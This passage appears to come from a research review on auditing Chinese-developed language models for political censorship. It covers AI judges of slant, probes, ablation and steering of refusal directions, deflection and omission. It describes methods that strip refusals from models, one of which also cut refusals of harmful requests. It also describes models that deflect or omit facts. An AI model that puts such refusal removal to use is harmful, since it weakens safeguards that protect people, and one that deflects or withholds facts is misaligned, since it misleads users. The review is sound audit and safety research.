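A lack of knowledge cannot explain every slanted answer, and GLM-Z1 is an especially clear example. It gave detailed, historically accurate replies to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions on Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, and slanted many of its other answers. The same weights produced both sets of replies, so the model had at least some of the information. The difference between languages may still come from the training data rather than a rule set by Zhipu.

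### How reliable are AI judges of political slant?

The slant scores come from a single AI judge, and Frank's own tests give reason to distrust its absolute figures. A person and three AI models sorted 96 replies from the ablation experiments into eight categories. Gemini labelled 43 replies as evasion in the Party's favour, but the human rater agreed on only 14. The rater considered about half of the other 29 partly factual and about a fifth accurate. Across all 96 replies, the human found evasion in 16 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 32 per cent, and Gemini in 45 per cent. The AI judges apparently reported more evasion because they mistook incomplete answers for politically motivated ones.

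Judges nearly always agreed on how to classify replies about Tiananmen but often split two or three ways on replies about the Uyghurs. Some frontier models refused to classify replies on these subjects, which further narrows the choice of judge.

A later study found an error in the opposite direction, so dividing the judge's figures by two or three would not reliably correct them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine models that take images as well as text. They used 200 politically sensitive or related images, altered versions of those images, and text-only questions, and collected 21,708 replies. Two AI judges recorded separately whether each reply refused and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. One model, for instance, described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military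 parade.

Three human experts labelled a sample of 200 replies. When the main judge, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged a reply as favouring the official account, most of the experts agreed 86 per cent of the time, but the judge caught only 44 per cent of the replies that most of the experts flagged. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share of such replies would be about twice the judge's figure. The experts did not agree closely with one another, scoring 0.39 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Different judges, instructions and definitions of slant could all contribute to the contrast with Frank. An auditor would have to check a judge against people for each new set of prompts.

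Despite the different error, Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern to Frank's across four generations of Qwen models.

| Model | Refusals | Replies favouring the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

With 2,412 replies from each model, chance is a much less plausible explanation than it is for Frank's 16. This is the closest thing to an independent replication of Frank's behavioural result, and it makes the rise in slanted answers considerably more credible. However, the models also differ in size and architecture, and the typical answer grew from about 200 characters to about 800. A longer answer has more room for an official phrase, and one such phrase could be enough for the judge to flag it. Alibaba may have changed its training, but longer answers would also make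 a tendency that was already there easier to detect.

The levels are well below Frank's because most of the prompts only asked the models to describe an image. When Yang and colleagues named the subject in text and asked the models to introduce it, 36.5 per cent of replies favoured the official account and 25 per cent were refusals. A keyword test for refusals caught 73 per cent of the refusals but only 4.6 per cent of the slanted replies.

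### Detection, routing and output

Frank divides a model's handling of a prompt into three stages to explain how models that recognise the same subject can treat it so differently. In detection, the model's activations differ between sensitive prompts and others. Routing is the learned process that turns this difference into a way of replying, such as refusing, slanting the answer or stating the facts. Output is the reply itself. Frank inferred this description from experiments, and other internal arrangements could produce the same behaviour.

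The usual test for detection is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Frank trained probes at several layers to separate 24 sensitive prompts from 24 controls, and they reached 100 per cent accuracy at every layer tested in all nine models. This is weak evidence that the models have a special representation of forbidden politics, because the same kind of probe also scored 100 per cent at separating food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. Probes even scored 100 per cent at nearly every layer of Qwen3-8B when Frank randomly shuffled the labels on the political prompts.

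In a plane, a straight line can separate any one corner of a triangle from the other two, so a linear classifier can reproduce any labelling of three points that do not lie on a line. In general, a flat boundary in d dimensions can split d + 1 points into any two groups, unless the points line up in some special way. Qwen3-8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions and Frank had 48 prompts, so a perfect boundary was bound to exist whatever the labels meant.

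In a harder test, Frank trained the probe on five of six subjects and had it classify prompts on the sixth. A probe that had only memorised its examples should do no better than chance, and probes trained on shuffled labels did score about 50 per cent in a similar test. With the true labels, accuracy on the subjects left out of training averaged between 93.8 and 100 per cent at each model's best layer. The models therefore represent something that Tibet, Tiananmen and the other subjects have in common. Frank chose the best layers after seeing the results, which inflates some models' scores. In a band of layers fixed beforehand, GLM-4 averaged 78.8 per cent and Phi 83.3 per cent.

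The subjects all concern the Chinese Communist Party and the controls do not, so a model that represents "Chinese politics" would pass the test whether or not its developer had restricted the topic. Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi each reached 99 per cent at their best layer. GLM-4 reached 94.8 per cent and still answered accurately. An auditor who finds such a representation knows that a restriction could use it, but does not yet have evidence that one does.

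Frank's example of detection without routing is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Probes could identify political prompts in its activations, but it refused none of them in English and only 6.2 per cent in Chinese. Frank concludes from these refusal rates that training never installed a policy. However, the study's table of slant scores does not include Yi, and three models in the table refused nothing while giving heavily slanted answers. Yi may well be unrestricted, but the study's main finding is a reason not to infer this from a refusal rate.

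### What happened when Frank removed the political direction

Frank ablated the political direction (sensitive prompts minus controls) in four models to test whether the signal that a subject is political triggers a restriction. According to the paper's abstract, this "eliminates censorship and produces accurate factual output" in most of them.

The human-labelled results come from far fewer replies: 32 without any intervention, 32 with the political direction ablated, and 32 with the safety direction (harmful requests minus harmless ones) ablated instead.

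| Reply | No ablation | Political direction ablated | Safety direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 46.9% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| Partly factual | 15.6% | 21.9% | 34.4% |
| Evasive in the Party's favour | 18.8% | 12.5% | 15.6% |
| Confabulated | 15.6% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Ablating the political direction raised the number of accurate replies from 15 to 17 out of 32 and lowered the number of evasive ones from six to four. Changes this small could easily be chance. The combined total of accurate and partly factual replies rose from 20 to 24 with the political direction ablated and to 25 with the safety direction ablated, so the results do not single out the political direction as the one that matters. Ablation also had little room to improve the replies, since the models already answered nearly half of the questions accurately. The heavily slanted replies appeared mainly in response to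 Chinese prompts, but these experiments used the English set. Frank has since revised the paper without changing these figures.

Frank treats Qwen3-8B separately because, with the political direction ablated, it stopped refusing but gave strikingly wrong answers. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign. Frank says that 72 per cent of its replies substituted a wrong event or date, but the accompanying table gives 39 per cent for wrong events and 20 per cent for wrong dates, or 59 per cent in total. The remaining 13 points match the replies labelled "generic filler", in which the model lost the topic altogether. Those replies also failed, but they did not substitute a wrong event or date.

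Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores its knowledge of these events along the same direction as the signal that they are sensitive. The strength of the intervention suggests another. Frank's formula is

h′ = h − α(h·v̂) v̂

where v̂ is the unit vector for the direction. Ordinary ablation uses α = 1, but in Qwen3-8B Frank used values of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20. The new projection is (1 − α) times the old one, so with α = 8 a projection of 3 becomes −21. This pushes the activation seven times as far in the opposite direction, to a place it might never reach in normal use. Frank notes that the text becomes less coherent at α = 20, and raters classed 19 per cent of the replies from the whole range as garbled. The wrong events may therefore be a result of excessive force and say little about where the model stores its facts.

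Frank offers Qwen3-8B as a contrast, since ablating its safety direction produced no wrong events. But the same α moves an activation less if its projection onto the direction is smaller, so two ablations at the same α may not be equally disruptive.

Other checks in the paper are only partly reassuring. Ablating a sentiment, formality or random direction changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points in any of five models, which is some evidence that the political direction matters for refusal in particular. Frank also repeated the Qwen3-8B experiment with separate prompts for choosing α and for testing it, because the original sets overlapped. The model refused almost none of the test prompts after ablation, but it had refused none before ablation either, so the repeat cannot confirm that ablation removes refusals. At two of the six layers, the model refused one of the eight prompts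 after ablation.

Frank's later paper, *How Alignment Routes*, describes these experiments more cautiously. The paper reports that ablation changed the form of the output in three of four models, and does not repeat the claim that ablation eliminated censorship.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Frank's main result about the models' internals is that the political and safety directions are nearly perpendicular in four of five models, with cosines around 0.05. When Frank recomputed the cosines on random resamples of the prompts, the 95 per cent intervals for those four models included zero at every layer. For the fifth, GLM-4, the cosine fell steadily from 0.93 in the early layers to −0.07 near the end, and with a broader set of political prompts its intervals also included zero. The perpendicularity is a more reliable finding than any from the ablations, because it doesn't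 depend on a judge or on a handful of replies.

The cosine of about 0.05 between the politics and safety directions is harder to interpret. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 1/√4096, or 0.016, of zero. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, so unrelated directions in a model tend to overlap somewhat more than that. We would therefore expect any two contrasts with little in common to be roughly this close to perpendicular. Frank's food-and-technology control for the probes would help here too. If that direction also has a cosine of about 0.05 with the safety direction, the figure for politics is unremarkable.

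Neither direction comes from comparing refused prompts with answered ones. Frank calls the second a "safety refusal direction", but it is closer to the harmfulness direction that Zhao and colleagues distinguished from refusal. Suppose a model represents politics and harm along two perpendicular axes, and a later component adds the two signals and writes the sum along a third axis, which triggers refusal. Ablating the third axis would remove both kinds of refusal, even though the first two axes are perpendicular. We therefore can't tell from the angle between two directions whether the model combines them later.

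Frank accepts that perpendicular directions can interact in more complex ways, and gives the example that ablating the safety direction in Qwen3-8B removes political censorship although the cosine is only about 0.05. Removing the censorship this way would be a good demonstration that perpendicular directions need not be causally independent. But "removes" is too strong, because in Frank's table for this experiment 35 per cent of the replies are open refusals, another 23 per cent are evasive, and none is fully accurate. The ablation may have reduced the restriction, since the unmodified model almost always refused questions about Tiananmen, but the table has no baseline for the same prompts.

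Better evidence of interaction comes from related models. *Refusal Steering* reports experiments on a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters, in which the researchers used activation steering to make the model less restrictive about Chinese politics. The rate of political refusals fell from 89 to 33 per cent. Refusals of plainly harmful requests fell too, from 99 to 55 per cent, although the researchers wanted to keep those. In a reasoning model of the same size, refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 to 78 per cent. (The study's judge counted official-line answers and changes of topic as political refusals, which partly explains why the starting rates are so much higher than Frank's.)

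In a Qwen3 model with 80 billion parameters, the same method cut political refusals from 92 to 24 per cent and left refusals of harmful requests at 99 per cent. The researchers suggest that a larger model can represent different kinds of refusal separately, while a small one represents them together. But when they used seven other steering vectors for the large model, computed with different formulas and training prompts, refusals of harmful requests fell to between 81 and 92 per cent. Whether the method can remove one restriction without weakening the other therefore depends on how the researcher estimates the vector as well as on the model.

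An auditor should therefore test whether political and safety restrictions share a mechanism by intervening on one and measuring the replies on both. Perpendicular directions don't show that the restrictions are independent, nor does the fact that both produce refusals show that they share a mechanism.

No outside group appears to have repeated Frank's internal experiments. Frank's follow-up traces how a political prompt leads to a refusal, but Qwen3-8B refused only nine of 120 sensitive prompts on 15 subjects, and eight of those nine were about Tiananmen. Three AI models sorted the other 111 replies into finer categories. Frank reliably checked only the distinction between refusal and non-refusal against human labels, and says that policies which do not end in refusal "may be organized differently". The internal steps between recognising a subject and giving a slanted answer about it are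 still largely unknown.

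## How does deflection escape a count of refusals?

A deflection changes the subject, sends the user elsewhere or stays vague, whereas a one-sided answer at least addresses the question. The user doesn't get what they asked for, but the reply may not look like a refusal. Liu and colleagues' study of ten models gives some idea of how common this is, because they varied political requests one feature at a time and recorded partial help separately from refusal.

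### The same petition in Canada and China

Liu and colleagues wrote 12 requests from an "ordinary citizen" about each of 18 policies, such as a new minimum wage, for a total of 216 political requests. The citizen either supports or opposes the government's policy, and wants either to organise other people (in a strike or a petition, for instance) or to write something alone. All the activities are lawful and peaceful. The setting is China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and only the cities and the government's name differ between settings. Another 12 requests concern apolitical activities such as book drives and yoga meet-ups.

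The models refused the following shares of the political requests in English.

| Models | China | Foreign country | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese-developed | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US-developed | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese-developed models were ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and a DeepSeek model. General caution about politics can't explain a 62-point gap between requests that differ only in a few names. The 24 per cent for foreign countries is mostly due to Doubao, which refused 61 per cent of those requests, while the other three refused 11 to 13 per cent.

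The US-developed models also refused requests about China far more often than the other requests, so this kind of gap alone doesn't show that a model follows Chinese policy. A model might hesitate to help organise a strike in a country where strikers risk arrest, but that explanation fits poorly with the Chinese-developed models refusing requests to organise people in support of the government more often (53.7 per cent) than requests to write something critical alone (41.7 per cent). Overall, they refused 59.7 per cent of requests to organise and 32.6 per cent of requests to write. On the apolitical requests, organising raised refusals by only about 8 percentage points. This contrast between political and apolitical organising is uncertain, since one of the study's tests gives p = 0.037 but another, which accounts for there being only four models, gives p = 0.26.

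When a user asked for help organising a petition in a Canadian city, Kimi supplied "a practical framework". When the cities were Chinese, Kimi pointed the user to official channels and added that citizens may express their opinions "in accordance with the law". Liu and colleagues counted this as a refusal because it gave none of the requested help. The words they quote contain no apology and no statement that the model cannot assist, so a search for stock refusal phrases could easily count the reply as an answer.

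### More deflection in Chinese

The researchers then put the same requests to the four Chinese-developed models in Chinese. The gap in refusals between requests about China and those about foreign countries fell from 62.2 points to 18.4. An auditor who counted only refusals might conclude that the models are much less sensitive about China when the user writes in Chinese.

Deflection explains roughly a third of the difference between the two languages. It made up 23.0 per cent of political answers in Chinese and 2.2 per cent in English. When the researchers counted deflections as non-compliance, the Chinese-language gap widened from 18.4 to 32.3 points, because deflections were about 14 points more common on requests about China than on requests about foreign countries. The effect of organising hardly changed, from 29.9 to 26.9 points. The rest of the difference between the languages could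 come from fewer refusals about China, more refusals about foreign countries, or both.

The 23 per cent deflection rate includes only hedged or heavily qualified replies that still give part of the requested help. The study codes a reply that only redirects the user as a refusal, so Kimi's reply about the petition counts as a refusal. If the definition of deflection included pure redirection, the rate would be higher.

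The denominator of the 23 per cent is also unclear. The main text gives 23.0 and the supplement 22.0, both as a share of "political answers". If that means all 864 replies (216 requests to each of four models), the two figures correspond to 199 and 190 deflections. If it means only the replies that were not refusals, there were considerably fewer deflections. For anyone estimating a refusal direction, the denominator matters much more than the one-point discrepancy.

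A more serious problem is that partial help is hard to label. Two AI reviewers sorted the 3,436 replies in the main English-language analyses into full help, partial help and refusal. They agreed on nearly all the refusals, but the first labelled only 30 replies as partial help and the second labelled 383, and they agreed on just five. The researchers settled the English disagreements by machine-assisted adjudication, but had not yet adjudicated the Chinese labels when they reported the results. The comparison of 2.2 with 23.0 per cent is therefore between adjudicated English labels and provisional Chinese ones. If one reviewer used the "partial" label as freely in Chinese as the second did in English, some of the apparent rise in deflection may come from the labelling. Human coders checked 480 replies and agreed closely with the AI labels, but they checked only whether a reply was a refusal,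 which is easier to judge.

The rise in deflection is still plausible, but its size is uncertain. It also may not be specific to models from Chinese developers, because the researchers ran the Chinese version only on those models. Frank's human raters found evasion in most of the Chinese-language replies from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. If GPT-5.5 or Claude also hedged more in Chinese, the cause might be how models in general handle political requests in that language.

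### Weights or serving stack?

Liu and colleagues queried the models through their providers' services, with any default system prompt the provider supplied. They counted blocks by a provider's content review as refusals. Their results therefore describe the products and cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of the serving stack.

The researchers offer two pieces of evidence on where the restriction might be. First, the two open-weight models also refused more requests about China, by 14.6 points. But that figure averages Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, so it gives little information about Chinese-developed weights in particular. Second, the researchers take the shift from refusal to deflection in Chinese as evidence that the form of a restriction depends on deployment. The shift doesn't show this, because the language is part of the user's message and a single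 set of weights can respond differently in two languages, as GLM-Z1 did in Frank's tests. To find out whether the weights produce the deflections, an auditor would have to run the downloaded model on the same requests without the provider's system prompt or filters.

### Models can recognise a distinction and ignore it

The Chinese-developed models refused many requests to write criticism, even though these involved no organising, possibly because they could not tell them apart from requests to organise. To test this, Liu and colleagues showed the same four models the requests in Chinese and asked whether each involved collective action. They used two wordings of the question, making 1,824 queries in total.

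DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled the requests to write alone in 617 of 648 cases (95.2 per cent) and the requests to organise in 647 of 648. The researchers say the 95.2 per cent covers political criticism, but judging by the number of cases, it also includes statements supporting the government. Doubao refused to classify 62 requests, 61 of them about political organising in China.

The task was easy because every request to organise a political activity mentions recruiting fellow residents, and every request to write stresses that the opinion is the user's own. The test shows that the three models can recognise the distinction when the wording makes it obvious, as it did in the requests they refused. The models refused 20.6 per cent of the requests they had labelled as not involving collective action (35.1 per cent for DeepSeek, 17.6 for Qwen and 7.9 for Kimi). These figures are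 provisional because they combine labels from the Chinese test with refusals from the English one. But inability to recognise the distinction is unlikely to explain most of the refusals.

As with Frank's probes, finding that a model represents a distinction does not tell an auditor whether the model acts on it.

### Searching for stock phrases

The simplest way to sort thousands of replies is to search them for stock refusal phrases, as Arditi and colleagues did. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compares this method with human labels on replies to 50 harmful instructions. The phrase search flagged no compliant replies as refusals, but it found only 36 per cent of the actual refusals. A classifier built from a language model found 84 per cent. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) gives an example of a refusal that a phrase search misses, in which the model objects that a request "perpetuates a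 harmful stereotype" but never says that it won't help.

Longer phrase lists can reduce the error. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) started with a standard list of refusal openings and, for each model, added openings from refusals the list had missed. They kept only openings that rarely matched non-refusals. Such a list would still miss a deflection that opens like an ordinary answer.

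Phrase searches can also count too many refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines requests from people defending computer systems. Its phrase search, which included ethics disclaimers and warnings about misuse, classified half of 200 replies as refusals, while three human annotators classified fewer. Such a search could easily miscount a reply that gives a warning and then helps.

Written rules for human or AI judges can settle some of these cases. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), the judge is instructed to count a soft deflection with no substantive content as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested material as compliance. Partial help on a political question fits neither rule well. A reply might explain petition law accurately but omit any advice on collecting signatures, and two sensible judges could disagree about whether to count it as a refusal.

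Deflection will be a minor source of error in many audits. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the refusals it examined were explicit. A count of refusals will miss more where deflection is common, which may include political questions in Chinese. User complaints may not reveal deflection either. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of 480 people, giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

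Phrase counts can also make an intervention look more successful than it was. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B questions about itself, such as what its system prompt was. An AI judge classed 65 per cent of the replies as formal refusals and 35 per cent as deflections, while a phrase-based classifier counted all of them as refusals. The researchers then switched off 250 internal features associated with such questions. The judge classed 40 per cent of the new replies as refusals, 50 per cent as deflections and only 10 per cent as neither. The phrase-based refusal rate fell from 100 to 35 per cent, so an auditor who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that the model now answered most of the questions. The percentages are rough because the researchers used no more than 20 test prompts of this kind.

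### How deflections distort a refusal direction

If a researcher groups prompts by how the model replied, errors in sorting the replies also affect the refusal direction. *ALTSTEER* groups prompts this way, with harmful prompts in both groups, so that the difference between the groups reflects the model's behaviour more than the subject. If the sorting method misses deflections, it puts the prompts that led to them in the answered group.

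Let μ_refused, μ_answered and μ_deflected be the average activations for prompts that the model really refused, answered and deflected. If a share p of the "answered" group consists of deflected prompts, the estimated direction is

r_est = μ_refused − [(1 − p) μ_answered + p μ_deflected]

The direction the auditor wants is r = μ_refused − μ_answered. Writing d = μ_deflected − μ_answered for the difference between deflected and answered prompts gives

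r_est = r − p d

The error is therefore p times d, and its effect depends on where the deflected prompts lie. In the earlier two-dimensional example, refused prompts average (4, 1) and answered prompts average (1, 1), so r = (3, 0). Suppose a quarter of the "answered" prompts were actually deflected.

| Average of deflected prompts | Estimated direction | Length | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), same as answered | (3, 0) | 3 | 0° |
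| (3, 1), close to refused | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0° |
| (2, 5), mostly different from both | (2.75, −1) | 2.93 | 20° |

If the model represents deflected prompts just like answered ones, the sorting error does no harm, but the direction can't detect deflection either.

If deflected prompts lie between the answered and refused ones, the estimate gets shorter but keeps its direction. Ablation works as before, but steering may need a larger multiple of the vector. With few prompts, random variation can also change the direction of a shorter vector more easily. But the auditor may notice the mistake, because the deflected prompts project at 3, well above the answered prompts at 1, even though the phrase search put them in the same group.

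Rotation is worse because here it makes the deflected subject look less restricted than an ordinary one. In the last row, the deflected prompts would project at 2 onto the correct direction, somewhat above the 1 of answered prompts, so a careful auditor might notice them. On the rotated estimate, refused prompts project at 3.42, answered prompts at 0.60 and deflected prompts at 0.17. The deflected prompts fall below the answered ones because sorting them incorrectly tilted the estimate away from them.

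The share of deflections at which this happens follows from the same formula. Deflected prompts project below answered ones when

d·r < p |d|²

In the example, d = (1, 4), so d·r = 3 and |d|² = 17. The deflected prompts project below the answered ones once p exceeds 3/17, about 18 per cent. With fewer deflections in the group, they would still project above the answered ones, but by less than if the group had none.

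Experiments on other behaviours support this account. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted the examples used to compute steering vectors for traits such as power-seeking in three small models. Swapping some labels mainly shortened the vector, and replacing some examples with ones that consistently showed a different behaviour also rotated it. Steering mostly still worked with 10 to 20 per cent of the data corrupted, but could get much worse beyond that. That range doesn't transfer directly to deflection, because Anderson and colleagues corrupted both groups. Swapping a share p of the pairs multiplies the vector by 1 − 2p, while moving the same share of refused prompts into the answered group multiplies it by 1 − p.

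For a phrase search that misses every deflection, p depends on the denominator in Liu and colleagues' study. If the 23 per cent counts only replies that were not refusals, p is 0.23. If it counts all replies, p is larger, and would be 0.46 if the models had refused half of the requests. In English, p would be about 0.02 to 0.04. The missed deflections could therefore seriously distort a direction estimated from Chinese prompts while barely affecting one estimated from English prompts to the same model. This is only a calculation, because nobody can read activations through a hosted service. The deflections also may not come from the weights at all.

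It is also unclear whether real deflections would shorten the direction or rotate it. Joad and colleagues found that different types of refusal have distinct but overlapping directions, which suggests that deflections would do some of both. When Khindkar and Povarova strengthened the features associated with questions about the model itself, Gemma deflected 7 of 50 harmless questions, for instance by replying that a language model cannot personally learn Spanish. Strengthening features associated with harmful requests instead produced refusals on safety grounds for 8 of the 50, and strengthening random features produced none in 150 attempts. The directions for the two kinds of prompt had a cosine similarity of 0.25. If political deflections are as distinct from refusals as these were, rotation is a real concern, but neither study tested them.

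### Keeping deflections out of the answered group

An auditor could avoid most of the contamination by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, as Arditi and colleagues did, since a model has little reason to deflect a harmless one. But in most of the models Frank tested, political prompts barely project onto the direction found this way. An auditor who wants a direction for political refusals therefore needs political prompts, which are the most likely to draw deflections.

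Graded labels are a partial remedy. *Refusal Steering* describes an estimator that weights each example by a refusal score, so clear cases count more than doubtful ones. This helps if the judge gives a deflection an intermediate score, but not if the judge mistakes it for a full answer. Anderson and colleagues had some success with a robust average that gives less weight to examples far from the centre of their group. It worked less consistently when the unwanted behaviour resembled the intended one, and deflection may well resemble refusal.

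Sorting the replies into three groups would be better still. If deflected prompts have their own group, the auditor can estimate r without them and also compute d, then test by ablation whether d influences deflection. Reliable labels for the third group are hard to get, since even Frank's human raters often disagreed about which replies were evasive.

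## How can omission and one-sidedness be measured?

An omission is harder to spot than a deflection because the reply addresses the question and may contain nothing false. Every answer leaves out most of what could be said, so an auditor must decide what a complete answer would contain before calling a fact missing. For example, omitting the famine of 1959 to 1961 from a paragraph about Mao Zedong looks like a restriction, whereas omitting his poetry looks like brevity, but only to a reader who already thinks the famine matters more.

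Researchers have looked for standards that don't rest on their own sense of what matters. Some compare an answer with the points other models mention, a reference answer, or the model's own reasoning. Others count official talking points or compare answers to paired questions, instead of measuring completeness. The same answer can get very different results under different standards.

### Scoring one answer

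In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions to nine models. One Chinese model answered a question about internet censorship in China by emphasising that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites.

Suppose a model gives a slightly fuller answer in the same style, saying that the government manages the internet lawfully, blocks some foreign websites that break its rules, makes platforms remove harmful material such as pornography and fraud, and does all this to protect the public. An auditor might check this invented answer against six facts. The last column, also invented, shows how many of 14 models mention each fact.

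| Fact | In the answer? | Models that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The state blocks foreign websites | Yes | 14 |
| The blocking system has a name, the Great Firewall | No | 12 |
| Platforms must remove posts | Yes | 13 |
| The removed posts include criticism of the government | No | 11 |
| People have gone to prison for their posts | No | 6 |
| The government says it is protecting the public | Yes | 9 |

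A simple score divides the weight of the missing facts by the weight of all the facts:

omission rate = (total weight of missing facts) / (total weight of all facts)

The answer omits three of the six facts, so the omission rate is 50 per cent if all facts have equal weight. If the auditor gives double weight to the facts about criticism and prison, the rate is 5/8, or about 63 per cent. If the auditor instead merges the two facts about blocking into one and accepts the answer's vague version of it, the rate is 2/5, or 40 per cent. The rate can therefore differ by more than 20 points between auditors who agree on what the answer contains.

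A high omission rate can also result from short answers rather than a restriction. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs the same model's rate on a comparable subject that its developer has no reason to restrict, such as internet censorship in Iran. If the model omits 45 per cent of an equivalent list about Iran, it probably just writes short answers. If it omits only 10 per cent, brevity probably doesn't explain why it omits 50 per cent of the list about China.

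### Agreement between models

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, took their list of facts from the models themselves. They analysed 156,486 replies to the request "Tell me about [name]", covering 2,371 political figures. The replies came from 14 models developed in the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supported.

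Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified whether each description presented the person as advancing or harming each of the UN's 17 development goals and each of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and as committing or fighting any of 14 international crimes, including genocide and corruption. The researchers excluded refusals and descriptions that did not match the person. If the same point about someone appeared in descriptions from at least 80 per cent of the remaining models, they counted its absence from any other model's description as an omission.

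For 9 per cent of 310 figures from developed countries other than the United States, OpenAI's GPT-4o left out a crime that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Claude, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan and Russia's YandexGPT tended to omit the most. Wenxiaoyan is the most interesting of the three for an auditor because it seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but had a high omission rate for them.

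However, the same three models wrote the shortest answers, on average less than half as long as those from DeepSeek and Qwen. Noels and colleagues did not correct for length, so their ranking may partly reflect how much each model writes. The rates for China are also fragile. The models reached a consensus on only 9 of 57 figures born there, so a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 points. The researchers themselves say the results are not clear-cut.

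A consensus can also be wrong. If most models repeat a doubtful accusation because they learned it from the same sources, a more careful model that leaves it out scores worse. Noels and colleagues warn that their mostly Western panel might exaggerate omissions by non-Western models.

The threshold can also hide omissions by non-Western models. Three of the panel's 14 models are Chinese. If all three leave out a crime that the other 11 mention, only 78.6 per cent of the panel mentions it. That is below the 80 per cent threshold, so none of the three is counted as omitting it. If one of the three instead refuses to discuss the person, 11 of the remaining 13 models mention the crime, or 84.6 per cent. The other two Chinese models are then counted as omitting it, even though their answers haven't changed.

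In the invented example, the 80 per cent rule keeps only the facts that at least 12 models mention, which are the blocking, its name and the removal of posts. The answer misses one of these three, so its rate falls from 50 per cent to 33. The removal of political criticism drops off the list because only 11 models mention it. Lowering the threshold to 75 per cent would restore that fact, but not the prison sentences. A consensus rule is likely to leave out facts that several developers restrict.

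The models in the study are from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The method would still work on current models, preferably with a fixed answer length and a list of expected points that does not depend on the models being tested.

### Reference answers and length

Pan and Xu wrote down in advance what an answer had to contain. Their 145 questions cover events that Chinese censors suppressed on social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question in 100 separate conversations. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key components of the reference answer. For instance, an answer about Gao Yu had to identify her as a journalist who was arrested.

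About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's Chinese-language responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. The rate was about 8 per cent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, two Chinese models from 2023, but BaiChuan also refused 60 per cent of the questions. DeepSeek refused about 36 per cent. If the inaccuracy rates are shares of all responses, including refusals, then about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate, and about a third of DeepSeek's.

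The scoring agreed with human judgements 83 per cent of the time. The 17 per cent disagreement rate is as large as many of the inaccuracy rates, so differences of a few points between models are weak evidence, but DeepSeek's gap is large enough to take more seriously.

This measure also captures more than omission. Pan and Xu describe three kinds of inaccurate answer. In the first, the model disputes the question, as when one replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. In the second, it avoids the key information, as in the example about internet censorship. In the third, it invents facts, as when one described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Noels and colleagues would have discarded that last answer as a mismatch. Pan and Xu counted it as a sign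 of censorship, though they acknowledge that such answers can also come from a lack of knowledge.

The measure misses partial omissions. The invented answer about internet censorship would probably pass because it mentions blocked websites and deleted posts, even though it leaves out political criticism and prison sentences.

Pan and Xu also use answer length as a sign of missing content. They report that Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, even with refusals excluded. Their supplement gives the averages and also covers the 30 questions they considered less sensitive, on subjects such as Deng Xiaoping and the law against domestic violence. The table shows the average number of characters per answer, excluding refusals. For models they ran at several settings, it gives the mean across those settings.

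| Model | All 145 questions | 30 less sensitive questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 406 | 591 | −31% |
| Ernie Bot | 247 | 322 | −23% |
| BaiChuan | 337 | 422 | −20% |
| ChatGLM | 447 | 457 | −2% |
| GPT-4o | 982 | 1,114 | −12% |
| GPT-4 | 386 | 415 | −7% |
| Llama 2 | 318 | 322 | −1% |

Comparing each model's answer lengths on different questions is more informative than comparing models with each other, which is misleading. DeepSeek and ChatGLM both wrote longer answers than GPT-4, and much of the overall gap comes from GPT-4o, whose answers were more than twice as long as those of almost any other model. DeepSeek's answers were 31 per cent shorter across all the questions than on the less sensitive ones, while GPT-4o's were only 12 per cent shorter. The full set includes the 30 less sensitive questions, so the drop on the sensitive ones alone must be steeper.

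Some drop is expected, because there is less to write about a protest in one village than about Deng Xiaoping. The GPT-4o results roughly indicate the size of that effect, and DeepSeek's drop is much larger. This is reasonable evidence that DeepSeek kept its answers short on sensitive subjects, but it doesn't show which facts were missing. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and even the DeepSeek and GPT-4o versions are from 2025.

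### The model's own reasoning

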